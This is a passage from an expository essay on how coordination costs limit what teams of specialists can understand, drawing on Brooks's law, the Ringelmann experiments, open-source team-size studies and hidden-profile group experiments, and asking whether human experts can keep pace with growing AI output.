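# Coordination costs as a limit on what teams of specialists can understand

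## What each added specialist brings and costs

Coordination cost is the time and effort that a group spends on dividing work, communicating, waiting and joining results, rather than on the work itself. Most research on it concerns groups that produce something, such as pins, software or scientific papers, but it also affects what a group can understand. When a body of knowledge outgrows one person, people divide it among specialists, who then have to explain their parts to one another, check them and integrate them. Integration means fitting the parts together so that the group can explain, check and use the result as a whole.

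The growth of coordination costs matters more now that AI systems produce large amounts of research and software, because a developer can increase that output by running more copies. People who want to keep understanding the output can recruit more experts. Whether that is enough depends on how much each new expert adds to the group's usable understanding, meaning the amount of new knowledge its members can together explain, check and apply.

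### Why research needs specialists

The economist Benjamin Jones gave the standard account in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Researchers have to learn what is already known before they can add to it, and each generation's discoveries can give the next more to learn, which Jones calls the burden of knowledge. Researchers can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or they can learn a narrower field, which leaves them dependent on colleagues. One of his examples is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. Federico Faggin knew how, and was probably the only person in the world who did.

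In US patents from 1975 to 1999, Jones found that the average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about eight months a decade. Solo inventors became about 6% less likely each decade to switch technical fields between patents, which Jones takes as a sign of growing specialization. Teams were larger on patents that built on a larger tree of earlier ones. Drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices.

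Age at first patent hardly differed between fields and was about 29 in 31 of 36 categories. Jones offers a possible reason with a model that treats the knowledge behind one kind of product as a circle, of which each inventor learns a share b. An invention needs the whole circle, so the team must have 1/b members, rounded up. An inventor who masters a third of the circle needs two partners, and one who masters a fifth needs four. People choose a field partly for its expected earnings, and crowding evens out earnings until the same amount of study pays equally well in every field. In a deeper field, that amount of study covers a smaller share of the circle, so inventors work in larger teams instead of starting later.

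Teams could also have grown because communication became cheaper, equipment became more expensive, or rules about who counts as an author loosened. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, used the fall of the Soviet Union to separate these causes from the burden of knowledge. Soviet mathematicians had worked in near isolation and were far ahead in some subfields, such as partial differential equations, but not in others. After 1990, mathematicians elsewhere had much more to learn in the subfields where the Soviets had been strong. Average team size in those subfields rose from 1.34 to 1.78, compared with 1.26 to 1.55 in the others, and a fuller statistical comparison put the extra growth at 8%. Authors in the Soviet-rich subfields also specialized more. Cheaper communication probably doesn't explain the difference,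 since it should have affected all subfields. Competition from Soviet emigrants doesn't seem to explain it either, since the result also appears in Japanese journals and, according to the version published as *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), does not vary with the local number of Soviet scholars. This is good causal evidence that the burden of knowledge has a modest effect on team size, but the other explanations could still account for some of the growth.

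Newer data only partly fit the theory. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, examined 47,959 articles from six fields. They estimate that teams grew by 37.3% between 2010 and 2022, while the topics within a paper moved closer together. But established researchers did not become measurably narrower, and the slight rise in their estimated breadth was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The trends did not change in any consistent way after 2022, when generative AI tools spread. These studies count authors, topics and citations, so they describe how researchers organize production, but none of them measured how much coauthors understand of each other's parts.

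Specialists are also hard to move between disciplines, so a field that suddenly has ten times as much to read cannot simply bring in experts from neighboring fields. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that applicants who change discipline face a penalty as early as PhD admission, before they have a reputation or network to lose. Those who enroll are less likely to graduate. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty, though the evidence is only suggestive.

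### What stops people from dividing work further

Adam Smith held that the size of the market limits the division of labor: a village cannot keep a full-time maker of door hinges busy. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, answered that in modern economies the limit more often lies in the cost of combining specialists. They write the net output per member of a team as

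y = B(H, n) − C(n)

where n is the number of members and H is the general knowledge available to them. The benefit B rises with n, because each member can concentrate on a narrower range of tasks and get better at it. The coordination cost per member, C, rises with n too. The best team size is the one at which a further specialist would add as much to C as to B. If the market runs out of people before that point, Smith was right.

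Becker and Murphy argue from everyday cases that the size of the market usually does not limit specialization. A large city has many pediatricians with similar skills. Each could specialize in a few childhood diseases and learn more about them, but parents often do not know what is wrong with their child and would have to go from one doctor to the next. Historians could specialize in periods of a few years, but they would then spend their time consulting the historians of the years on either side. Becker and Murphy also ask why the several pin factories in Smith's England did not merge and divide the work more finely. As knowledge grows, the benefit of specializing increases and so does the best n, which agrees with Jones.

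These are illustrations, not measurements, and Becker and Murphy concede that a follower of Smith could reinterpret them. They also use "coordination" broadly, to include shirking and members who make demands by threatening to hold up the team's work, as well as time spent talking.

*The Demand for Coordination* disputes this conclusion. In its model, specialization is limited mainly by how much discretion employees have, and easier communication often leads to less specialization. An organization can fix everyone's task in advance, so that specialists have little left to discuss, or it can give people broad tasks and let them talk. This is a fair point about factories, but it is less helpful for research, where nobody can write detailed instructions for reaching a result that nobody has yet.

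### How large a group can usefully get

In a simple model of coordination, each pair of people who may need to talk counts as one communication channel. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 channels, because each member can pair with n − 1 others and n(n − 1) counts every pair twice. Two people have one channel, ten have 45, and 80 have 3,160. Doubling a large group roughly quadruples the number of channels.

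Let each member bring a hours of work a week, and let each channel use up c hours, shared between the two people at its ends. Then

net output = a·n − c·n(n−1)/2

A newcomer to a group of *n* people brings *a* hours of work and opens *n* channels, each of which takes *c* hours, so the group gains *a* − *c*·*n*. This gain shrinks with every arrival and eventually turns negative. That is one of the ideas behind Brooks's law, the 1975 rule by Fred Brooks that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Net output peaks at *n* = *a*/*c* + 1/2, where its derivative is zero.

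With a 40-hour week and one hour per channel, net output peaks at 40.5 members. Groups of 40 and 41 both deliver 820 hours, because the forty-first member's 40 hours go entirely into 40 new channels. At the peak, about half of all working time goes into coordination, and at 81 members all of it does, so net output is zero. Output per person in this model is highest for somebody working alone, because the formula leaves out the gain from specialization that Becker and Murphy put into B. The model suits a job that is too big, or draws on too many fields, for one person to do.

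If 80 people work in a single group where everyone talks to everyone, coordination takes 3,160 of their 3,200 hours and leaves 40 for work. Suppose they instead form eight groups of ten, and one link person in each group talks to the other seven link persons. Each group has 45 internal channels, for a total of 360, and the link persons have 28 among themselves. At the same one hour per channel, the 388 channels leave 2,812 hours for work, about 70 times as many as in the single group, so a group's structure matters as well as its size.

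The same pattern can extend to 800 people, with 80 groups of ten combined into eight divisions of ten groups, and a link person for each group and each division. There are then 3,988 channels, or about five per person. That is nearly the same as for 80 people, so output grows almost in proportion to headcount.

The calculation assumes modular work, meaning work divided into parts that meet at a few agreed points, so that most members need not talk to each other. It also assumes that a link person can convey whatever the other groups need to know about ten people's work in the same hour a week that any two colleagues need. That may be true for a parts list, but it is much less obvious for ten people's reasons for believing a theorem. The eight people at the top of the 800 each have to speak for a hundred.

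### What rope-pulling showed

In the 1880s Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, carried out an early test of the channel model when he measured how hard men could pull a load. He was mainly interested in methods of pushing and pulling and compared groups with individuals only in passing, as Kravitz and Martin (1986) established in *Ringelmann rediscovered* when they located his original report. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979) gives his best-known figures as 63 kg for a man alone, 160 kg for three men and 248 kg for eight. Eight men pulled less than four times as hard as one. The fall in output per member as a group grows is now known as the Ringelmann effect.

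In 1972, the psychologist Ivan Steiner defined a group's potential as what its members could achieve if they combined their individual performances perfectly, and process loss as the amount by which the group falls short. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, divide this loss into lost effort, when members pull less hard in a group, and lost coordination, when they pull at different moments and in different directions. Ringelmann mainly blamed lost coordination, the "lack of simultaneity of their efforts" (quoted in Simply Psychology's *Social Loafing in Psychology*), but he also noticed that each man trusted his neighbor to do the pulling.

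Steiner found that the loss in Ringelmann's data was proportional to the number of pairs. Three men fell 29 kg short of their potential, about 10 kg for each of their three pairs, and eight men fell 256 kg short, about 9 kg for each of their 28 pairs. With a = 63 kg per man and c = 9 kg per pair, the model's total pull peaks at seven or eight men.

Later experiments did not confirm this. Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, had 17 groups of six students pull a taut rope on spoken commands, in a frame with angled footrests. Pairs reached 91% of their potential and trios 82%. Both results amount to a loss of 18% of one man's pull for each pairing within the group, as the channel model requires. Groups of six should then have dropped to 55%, but they reached 78%, so the loss per pairing had halved. Ingham and colleagues suspect that their equipment and commands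 prevented many of the coordination errors that Ringelmann's men could make. If so, good organization can reduce the loss from each channel.

They then isolated the effect of reduced effort by having a blindfolded student pull alone while trained helpers behind him only pretended to pull. Students who believed they had two partners pulled at 85% of their solo strength, and those who believed they had five pulled at 86%. The real groups of six had pulled at 78%, which suggests that reduced effort accounted for more than half of the loss, though the two experiments differed slightly in procedure. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck cite the same research to claim that poor coordination caused most of the loss, but these numbers do not support that.

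Latané and colleagues used shouting to separate lost effort from lost coordination in the same way. Students wearing blindfolds and headphones shouted in real groups, or alone while believing that others were shouting too. Real pairs produced 66% of their potential and real groups of six produced 36%. Students who only believed they were in a pair or a group of six produced 82% and 74%. Lost effort therefore accounted for 18 points of the shortfall in pairs and 26 in groups of six, while lost coordination accounted for 16 and 38. The coordination figure includes sound waves cancelling one another, which has no counterpart in an office. Still, the pattern agrees with the rope experiments. People reduce their effort when a few others join them and reduce it only a little more as the group grows, but coordination losses can keep growing.

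In these physical tasks, a group's potential is the sum of what its members can do, but understanding seldom adds up that way. In Steiner's scheme, as Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck present it, a task is disjunctive if one good answer settles it, and the group's potential is that of its best member. If each person has an even chance of solving the problem, two people have a 75% chance between them and three have 87.5%, while a twentieth adds almost nothing. A conjunctive task, such as getting a roped party past an overhang, fails if any member fails. Becker and Murphy assume the same in their model, where output equals that of the least productive task.

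A team often needs only one member to succeed in order to find a result, but making sure that a result assembled from many specialists' parts is sound tends to depend on all of them. Suppose that 40 specialists each have a 98% chance of getting their own part right and passing it on intact, and that their errors are independent. The chance that the whole result is right is then 0.98^40, or about 45%. Checking can raise that chance, but it also requires coordination.

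### How many experts it takes to keep pace

Whether more experts can keep up with growing output depends on how their usable understanding scales. Suppose it grows as n^θ, where n is the number of experts and θ (theta) is the scaling exponent. When θ = 1, twice as many experts understand twice as much, and when θ is below 1, each added expert contributes less than the last. If the output that people need to understand grows g-fold, the number of experts must grow by a factor of g^(1/θ) to keep up.

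| Growth in output | Experts needed at θ = 1 | at θ = 0.8 | at θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 times | 2.4 times | 4 times |
| 10 times | 10 times | about 18 times | 100 times |
| 100 times | 100 times | about 316 times | 10,000 times |

If a team's understanding grows as the number of specialists raised to the power 0.8, a tenfold increase in understanding takes about 18 times as many specialists, nearly double what proportional growth would require. With an exponent of 0.5, it would take 100 times as many, which few professions could supply.

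In a group where everyone talks to everyone, θ changes with the size of the group. With the 40-hour week and one-hour channels used above, it is about 0.86 for a group of ten, 0.67 for a group of twenty, and close to zero for a group of forty. An exponent measured in small teams is therefore a poor guide to large ones. Most available measurements are also of what teams produce, and they apply to understanding only if output and understanding grow together. The two may not, since a team can ship a program that no member could explain.

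Industry has expanded research on this scale before, given decades to do it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) calculate that keeping computer chip density doubling at a steady rate takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This figure measures production and doesn't separate the increase due to coordination from the increase due to harder problems.

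Even at θ = 1, adding specialists may not keep up with growing output. If output doubles every year while the number of experts grows by a tenth, then after five years there is 32 times as much to understand and only 1.6 times as many experts. Reorganizing them can't close that gap unless it also makes each of them far more productive. Training a specialist takes far longer than copying an AI worker. The inventors Jones studied were about 29 when they filed their first patent.

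The test assumes that understanding has to grow in step with output, which may be false. If AI systems produce a thousand proofs and only twenty matter to anyone, experts need to understand only those twenty, plus enough about the rest to be confident of the choice. Knowledge can also be simplified. One general theorem can replace many special cases, and Jones suggests that a scientific revolution may ease the burden of knowledge by leaving the next generation less to learn. Either selection or simplification could let a fixed number of experts keep up with rising output, whatever the value of θ, though selecting takes work and nobody can schedule a scientific revolution.

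What an added specialist contributes also depends on what counts as a group understanding something. In some groups one member understands the whole, and the others supply details and corrections. In others different members understand different parts, as with Hoff and Mazor's architecture and Faggin's chip design, and large scientific collaborations now depend on knowledge that no single member holds. If a result counts as understood only when somebody understands all of it, that person's capacity limits the group. More specialists can prepare better explanations for that person, but the exponent must eventually fall toward zero. If it's enough for the members to understand it between them, that limit disappears, and the difficulty becomes fitting the parts together, where an error may fall outside everyone's specialty.

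Friedrich Hayek, whom Becker and Murphy quote, saw an economy as a way of using knowledge "which is not given to anyone in its totality". Prices do much of the coordinating. When the price of graphite rises, a pencil maker uses less of it without learning whether a mine has flooded or a battery factory has opened. That is enough for applying knowledge, but explaining and checking it require somebody to find out why the price rose.

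## Software projects from IBM's OS/360 to open source

Coordination costs became a famous problem in software because of OS/360, IBM's operating system for its System/360 computers. Fred Brooks, who managed its design, described the project in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). More than 1,000 people worked on OS/360 at its peak, including writers, clerks and machine operators, and he estimated that IBM put about 5,000 person-years into it between 1963 and 1966. It came out late, needed more memory than planned, cost several times the estimate, and did not perform well until several releases after the first.

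Brooks particularly regretted how he had assigned the writing of the specifications. Ten architects offered to do it in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The manager of the 150 people who would build the control program, the core of the system, promised to do it on time and pointed out that his staff would otherwise sit idle. Brooks gave the job to the larger group, which also took ten months and wrote worse specifications. He estimated that the inconsistencies in them added a year to debugging.

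### Why more people can mean more delay

Managers estimated such projects in person-months, which count twelve people working for a month the same as one person working for a year. The unit suits a job such as cleaning hotel rooms, the example in Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*, because each cleaner can take a different room and doesn't need to know anything about the others. Brooks argued that most programming is different, and that adding people helps less than such estimates imply.

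Some tasks have to follow one another, and Brooks compared them to pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it. Programmers cannot test two modules together until both exist, and they may not find a second bug until they have fixed the first. If the longest chain of such tasks takes four months, a team of any size needs at least four months to finish.

Newcomers also have to learn the system from the people already working on it. A late project that hires therefore loses some of its experienced staff's time when it needs that time most, and newcomers who introduce bugs delay the work further. Training is the part of Brooks's argument that bears most directly on understanding, because it takes time for one person to pass on what they know about a program to another.

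Team members also have to communicate to keep up with what everyone else is changing. The team trains a newcomer only once, but has to maintain the extra communication channels for as long as the newcomer stays.

Brooks condensed all this into his law about adding people to late projects, which he himself called an outrageous oversimplification.

### Two people join a late project

Brooks gives the example of a job estimated at 12 person-months and assigned to three people for four months. After two months they have finished only the work planned for the first month. If the rest of the estimate is right, nine person-months of work remain. The three could do that in three more months and finish one month late. Finishing on time would take four and a half people, so the manager adds two.

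Suppose the newcomers spend the third month learning the system and one of the original three spends it teaching them. The other two complete two person-months of work, which leaves seven. Five trained people can do at most five person-months in the fourth month, so the project misses its deadline. But they could finish all seven in 1.4 months, and the project would end after 4.4 months instead of the five the original team would need alone.

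Brooks argues that the delay will be longer because of further losses. The team must redivide the job from three parts into five, which wastes some finished work and lengthens testing. It also has ten communication channels instead of three. If each channel takes one hour of a 40-hour week, the seven extra channels take 0.175 person-months every month, which hardly matters in a team this small. At the end of the third month, 7.175 person-months of work then remain, and the five people complete 4.825 a month after that, or 9.65 by the end of the fifth month. The project finishes later than it would have without the newcomers only if redividing the work takes more than the difference, about 2.5 person-months. That is plausible for a tangled program but unlikely for a tidy one.

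The result also depends on how much work is left. Suppose the whole estimate was too low by half, so that 18 person-months remain after the second month. The original three would then need until the end of the eighth month. With the same two newcomers, dividing the work again would have to add nearly eight person-months of work before it made the project any later. According to Wikipedia, the software writer Steve McConnell raised this objection in 1999, arguing that a chaotic project that seems three weeks from completion may really be six months away, which is enough time for new staff to become useful. Brooks's law is most likely to hold near the end of a project, and managers of late projects often misjudge how near the end is.

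### Brooks's remedies and second thoughts

To reduce the number of people making design decisions, Brooks took up a proposal by Harlan Mills, also of IBM, for a "surgical team" of ten. One programmer, the surgeon, designs and writes the program. A copilot knows the code well enough to discuss it, and the others test, build tools, edit the documentation and keep the records. A project of 200 people would have 20 surgeons, who would need 190 channels of communication to agree with one another, compared with 19,900 if all 200 people were programmers with an equal say.

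Brooks put an architect above the surgeons to give the system conceptual integrity, meaning that all its parts follow one set of design ideas. The 150 people who wrote the OS/360 specifications had failed to do this. The arrangement reduces communication by concentrating understanding in a few people. But a consistent system can then be no larger than its architect can understand, and the project is in trouble if the architect leaves.

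Data from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, give some support to the surgical team. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) describes a study by Murić and colleagues of projects with fewer than 20 contributors. They measured each project's "effective team size", which equals the headcount when everyone does the same amount of work and shrinks as the work becomes concentrated. A team of ten has an effective size of 1.7 if one member does 90% of the work and the other nine share the rest equally. Projects with a smaller effective size were more productive. But a project with one exceptional programmer would show the same pattern however it was organized, so this is weak evidence for deliberately setting up a surgical team.

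On OS/360, Brooks wanted every programmer to see the documentation of the whole system. The computer scientist David Parnas argued instead for what is now called information hiding, in which programmers know what another module does for them but are shielded from how it does it. Brooks rejected this idea in The Mythical Man-Month in 1975, but in the 1995 anniversary edition he wrote that Parnas had been right.

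Information hiding makes modular work possible in software, and it reduces coordination by reducing what people need to understand about each other's work. This works well for a team that has to deliver a program but less well for one that has to explain it, because each member knows the internals of one module and only the interfaces of the rest.

### Tests on commercial projects

The 1995 edition also took account of simulations by Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick. In their computer model of a software project, managers hire in response to delays, and newcomers take up experienced colleagues' time while they learn. Adding people to a late project in the model always made it more expensive but did not always make it later. Adding them early was much safer than adding them late. Brooks accepted this and kept his law as a rough first approximation, meant to stop managers from hiring automatically.

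Hsia, Hsu and Kung, quoted in Wikipedia, reached much the same result with their own simulation in 1999. In their model, adding staff delays a project only if enough of its tasks must be done in sequence. Because a simulation depends on its assumptions about training and communication, it can show the conditions under which the law would hold, but not how often real projects meet them.

QSM's *An Empirical Examination of Brooks' Law* found that software projects with large teams did not take notably longer than average. QSM sells tools for estimating software projects and drew the sample from its own database. Small projects with large teams finished in average time or faster, but this advantage disappeared at about 100,000 lines of code. Large teams also produced more defects, and they cost three times the average for a system of 50,000 lines and almost eight times the average for a million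 lines. If most of that cost was labor, roughly eight times as many people as average delivered a million-line system in about the average time. However, managers may have given large teams to projects that were already in trouble, which would make large teams look more harmful than they were.

*From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2015) reviews other industrial data, most of which point the same way. Productivity fell significantly with team size across 99 European Space Agency projects. A study of more than 4,000 industrial projects found that doubling the team does not halve the time. But a study of more than 600 Finnish projects found no significant departure from a proportional relationship between program size and hours worked, and some maintenance projects became more efficient with size, perhaps because teams could handle change requests in batches.

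All of these comparisons are between projects of different sizes. To test Brooks's law, researchers would have to compare similar late projects, some that added people and some that did not. The evidence that large teams are inefficient is therefore much stronger than the evidence that late additions cause delay.

### The open-source dispute

Open-source projects publish their code and a record of every change. Programmers submit changes in batches called commits, and each commit records who made it and when. Researchers can therefore count contributors and output week by week without asking a company for its files.

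Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, studied 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. They counted the commits and active developers in each five-day period of a project's history and fitted the scaling exponent that relates the two. The exponent averaged about 4/3, which means that doubling the number of active developers multiplied output by about 2.5. Each developer therefore seemed to produce more in a larger group.

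They offer two explanations for why output grows faster than the number of developers. One is that commits trigger further commits, for example when somebody fixes a bug in a colleague's new code or builds on a new function. The other is that a few developers do most of the work, and a larger group is more likely to contain one of them. Suppose the chance that a developer makes more than *r* commits falls as 1/*r*^μ. When μ is below 1, the most prolific member accounts for a large share of the total, and the typical combined output of *c* developers grows as *c*^(1/μ). With μ = 0.75, the exponent would be 4/3.

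The second explanation involves only better odds of having an exceptional member, not cooperation. It also does not fully fit the Apache web server, the project that Sornette and colleagues examine most closely. They measured μ at 0.92 there, which predicts an exponent of about 1.1, but they observed an exponent of 1.5.

Scholtes and colleagues found the reverse in 58 popular projects with 30,845 developers and 581,353 commits. They counted everyone who had committed in the previous 295 days as a team member, because a developer inactive for longer than that has less than a 10% chance of returning. They also argued that commits are a poor measure of work, since the average size of a commit varied by up to six orders of magnitude. They mainly measured work by how many characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the old code into the new.

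| | Sornette and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 164, mostly with fewer than 50 contributors | 58, each with at least 50 |
| Who counts as a member | anyone active in the same five days | anyone active in the last 295 days |
| Output | commits in five days | characters changed, or commits, in seven days |
| Exponent for total output | about 1.33 | 0.14 for characters, 0.25 for commits |
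| Output after doubling the team | 2.5 times | 1.1 times for characters, 1.2 times for commits |

At an exponent of 0.25, ten times the output would take 10,000 times as many people, and at 0.14, about 14 million times as many. No software manager has seen anything like that, so the low exponents must be due in large part to who is counted as a member. Many of the people on a 295-day list made one small fix and left.

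To find out whether coordination was responsible for the decline, Scholtes and colleagues built co-editing networks, linking two developers whenever one changed a line that the other had edited last. The number of links per developer stays low as a project grows if each developer keeps to separate code, but rises if everyone edits everything. Output per member tended to fall fastest in the projects where links per developer grew fastest. In ZF2, the most extreme of the large projects, output per member fell with an exponent of about −1.9, so when the team doubled, total output tended to fall to little more than half. This resembles what Brooks described, but projects also age as they grow, and ZF2 may have needed less new code by the time it had many contributors.

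Two of the three researchers behind the 2014 result replied in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016). They argued that averages mislead when a few people do most of the work, and that a sample of large projects was bound to miss an effect found mainly in small ones. They also restricted their claim to groups of at most 30 to 50 people active at once, so it offers little support for trying to keep up with growing output by adding hundreds of specialists.

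The 295-day rule counts anyone with a commit in that period, so one of their objections, that it leaves out people who committed only once, is wrong. Scholtes and colleagues also repeated the analysis without such people, and output per member still fell.

### How one record of commits gives both answers

Suppose a hypothetical project has ten regular developers. In a quiet five-day period, two of them make one commit each. Just before a release, eight of them make four commits each. The number of active developers has risen fourfold and the number of commits sixteenfold, from 2 to 32, which gives an exponent of 2. Nobody has joined the project, but more of its developers are working because of the deadline, and each is doing more.

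Another way to measure team size is to count everyone who has committed in the past 42 weeks. Suppose 10 regulars make 20 commits a week between them. The project becomes popular, and over the 42 weeks 90 visitors send in one small fix each, which adds about two commits a week. The team has grown from 10 to 100 and weekly output from 20 to 22, so the exponent is about 0.04, even though the regulars work as well as before. Both calculations are correct, but neither can be used to predict what an eleventh regular developer would add.

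Counting commits creates another problem because developers are considered active in a period only if they make at least one. Scholtes and colleagues concluded that commits must therefore grow at least in proportion to the number of active developers. Maillart and Sornette disproved this with an example in which the most active developer makes 10 commits, the second 10/√2, the third 10/√3 and so on. Five developers then make 32 commits and 25 make 86, so five times as many developers make only 2.7 times as many commits.

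The example holds only up to the hundredth developer, who makes exactly one commit, the minimum needed to be counted. Each additional developer adds at least one more, so the exponent climbs toward 1 however little the newcomers contribute. Large teams also tend to split their changes into smaller commits to avoid conflicts with each other's work, which further inflates the count.

Gut and Goldman tried to settle the disagreement by applying each side's method to the other side's projects. They also found that the 2014 study had counted the files edited in each commit instead of the commits themselves, which one of its authors confirmed. This may explain why Maillart and Sornette list 8.2 million commits by 15,650 contributors, or about 525 per contributor, while the projects of Scholtes and colleagues had about 19 per contributor.

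The choice of projects mattered less than both sides had thought. The table shows the number of projects in which total output grew faster than team size.

| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's, as published | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Sornette's, without its statistical filter | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes's, as published | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
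| Scholtes's, without each project's first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

Sornette's method kept only periods in which the fitted slope differed clearly from zero. This probably excluded periods in which more developers made little difference to output, which raised the average. Scholtes's method was distorted by the start of each project. Developers often write code privately and then upload it in bulk, so a team of one or two appears to produce an enormous amount in its first weeks, and every later team looks unproductive by comparison.

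When each side's method was applied to that side's own projects, the share of projects in which output grew faster than the team differed by 99 percentage points. Correcting both faults narrows the gap to 71 points, and applying the corrected methods to all the projects narrows it to 49. Gut and Goldman do not explain the rest. The most obvious remaining difference is that one method counts the people active in a five-day period and the other counts those active in the previous 295 days. The invented project suggests that this difference alone could produce a large gap.

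### Estimates from teams of every size

Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, designed their sample to avoid these problems. About 80% of the active collaborative projects they identified on GitHub had eight members or fewer, so a random sample is of little use for studying large teams. They instead sampled from ten size classes, from 2–4 members up to 872–1,711, for a total of 201 projects. They counted members and output over the same 42 weeks and left out the largest and smallest 2.5% of commits, which removes many bulk uploads. They used eight measures of output, including commits, lines, characters and functions changed.

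Output per member fell with team size on all eight. The exponent for total output was between 0.66 and 0.80, so doubling a team went with a 13% to 21% drop in output per member. At those exponents, a tenfold increase in output takes 18 to 33 times as many developers. These are probably the most useful figures to come out of the dispute, though team size explained only 2% to 11% of the variation in output per member. Small teams especially varied, from very productive to almost idle.

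Gote and colleagues estimate a steeper decline in productivity, of 22% to 30% per doubling of team size, when they compare teams whose members edit the code of equally many colleagues and spend the same share of their edits on other people's code. They use this result to explain how earlier studies could find the opposite. Up to about 50 developers, members of larger teams edit the code of more colleagues, and developers who do that tend to produce more, so a sample of mostly small teams can show productivity rising with team size. But somebody who writes a lot of code will touch more people's work as a result, so the number of colleagues may be a consequence of high output rather than a cause. The smaller estimated decline, of 13% to 21%, does not depend on which causes the other.

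A replication supports the direction of the result more than its size. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!... I did it again*, repeated the analysis on ten of the projects with four different programs for extracting data from code histories. Output per member fell with team size in every case. For commits, the estimates were close to the one from the original data on the same ten projects. For functions changed, the original data gave an exponent for total output of about 0.5, while the four programs gave between 0.05 and 0.10. Results on who edits whose code were even less consistent. Editing the code of more colleagues was associated with higher output under three of the programs and lower output under the fourth, which does not record the direction of an edit. This weakens the case that co-editing explains the decline in output per member, but not the evidence that the decline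 exists.

One large project suggests how a team can grow without its members all working more closely together. In *Reassessing Brooks' Law for the Free Software Community*, Capiluppi and Adams studied KDE, a collection of desktop software, from 1997 to 2007. They linked developers who had worked on the same files and measured the strength of these links. When KDE had between 50 and 230 developers, the links were about half as strong as when it had around ten, which they attribute to regular reorganization into separate teams. Above 250 developers, the links became stronger again, at times six times as strong as at the start, perhaps because some people worked in several teams at once. KDE's modular structure seems to have limited coordination for years and then stopped doing so. But sharing a file is only a rough sign of communication, and the study left out email and chat, where much of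 it takes place.

### What the record of changes leaves out

None of these studies measures who understands the code. Gote and colleagues treat output as only one part of a team's effectiveness, along with its members' satisfaction and its capacity to keep working well in the future. Maintainers depend on that capacity when they have to explain why a program does something or repair it after its author has left.

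The distinction between editing one's own code and editing someone else's is the closest these data come to measuring understanding. Gote, Scholtes and Schweitzer (2019), in *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net*, built a tool that separates the two, and their results from six open-source projects support the idea that coordination is a main cause of falling output per member. In the 2022 study of 201 projects, too, teams that spent more of their edits on other members' code produced less per person, probably partly because developers have to work out what a colleague's code does before they can safely change it. But such edits are also often repairs, and a repair may take a day of thought and change one line. The difference in output therefore can't be used to measure the effort of understanding a colleague's work.

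Headcounts are an equally poor guide to how many people know a system. Hoess and colleagues also replicated a study of turnover in five well-known open-source projects, including Jenkins and Rails. At least 80% of the developers at any time were either new or about to leave. A project with 100 developers may therefore have only 20 who stay long enough to learn how it works, and one cannot tell from the number of commits whether those 20 could explain it to anyone else. The data also leave out any maintainer who reads every change and could explain the whole system but doesn't write code.

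## Laboratory groups that must pool what members know

In a laboratory, researchers can control what each member of a group knows at the start and then test how much of it the others learn, which they can't do with a code history. Psychologists have often used a task called a hidden profile, in which members can identify the best option only by combining facts that different members hold.

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) illustrates the problem with three people who must choose between options A and B. Seven facts favor A, four favor B, and all eleven are equally convincing. All three people know the four facts for B and one of the facts for A. Each also knows two facts for A that the others don't.

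| | Facts for A | Facts for B | Better option on these facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Member Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Member Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | A, by 7 to 4 |

If they voted before discussing the choice, all three would choose B. A thorough discussion should change their minds, because each member can offer new information in favor of A and none can offer any for B.

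Stasser and Titus had students meet in groups of four to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two each had four good and four bad. In 18 groups, every member read everything. In the other 38, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, although together the four members had the complete profiles. Stasser and Titus told the students that their information might differ, and collected the descriptions before the discussion.

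When every member had read all the facts, 83% of groups chose A. When the facts were divided among members, 18% did, fewer than if they had chosen at random. In the version that made B look best, 61% of members preferred B before the discussion and 75% afterward, so discussion moved them further from A, the best candidate.

Before and after the discussion, the students also wrote down what they remembered about the candidates. Their recall comes closer to measuring understanding than the group's choice does, because it tests what each member knows. Discussion mainly strengthened their memory of the winner's good points, which most of them already knew. It did not improve their recall of facts that only one member had read.

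Later studies confirmed the pattern. Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 of them, summarized in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), found that groups talked much more about facts every member knew than about facts only one member knew. These groups were also far less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

### Why unique facts stay out of the discussion

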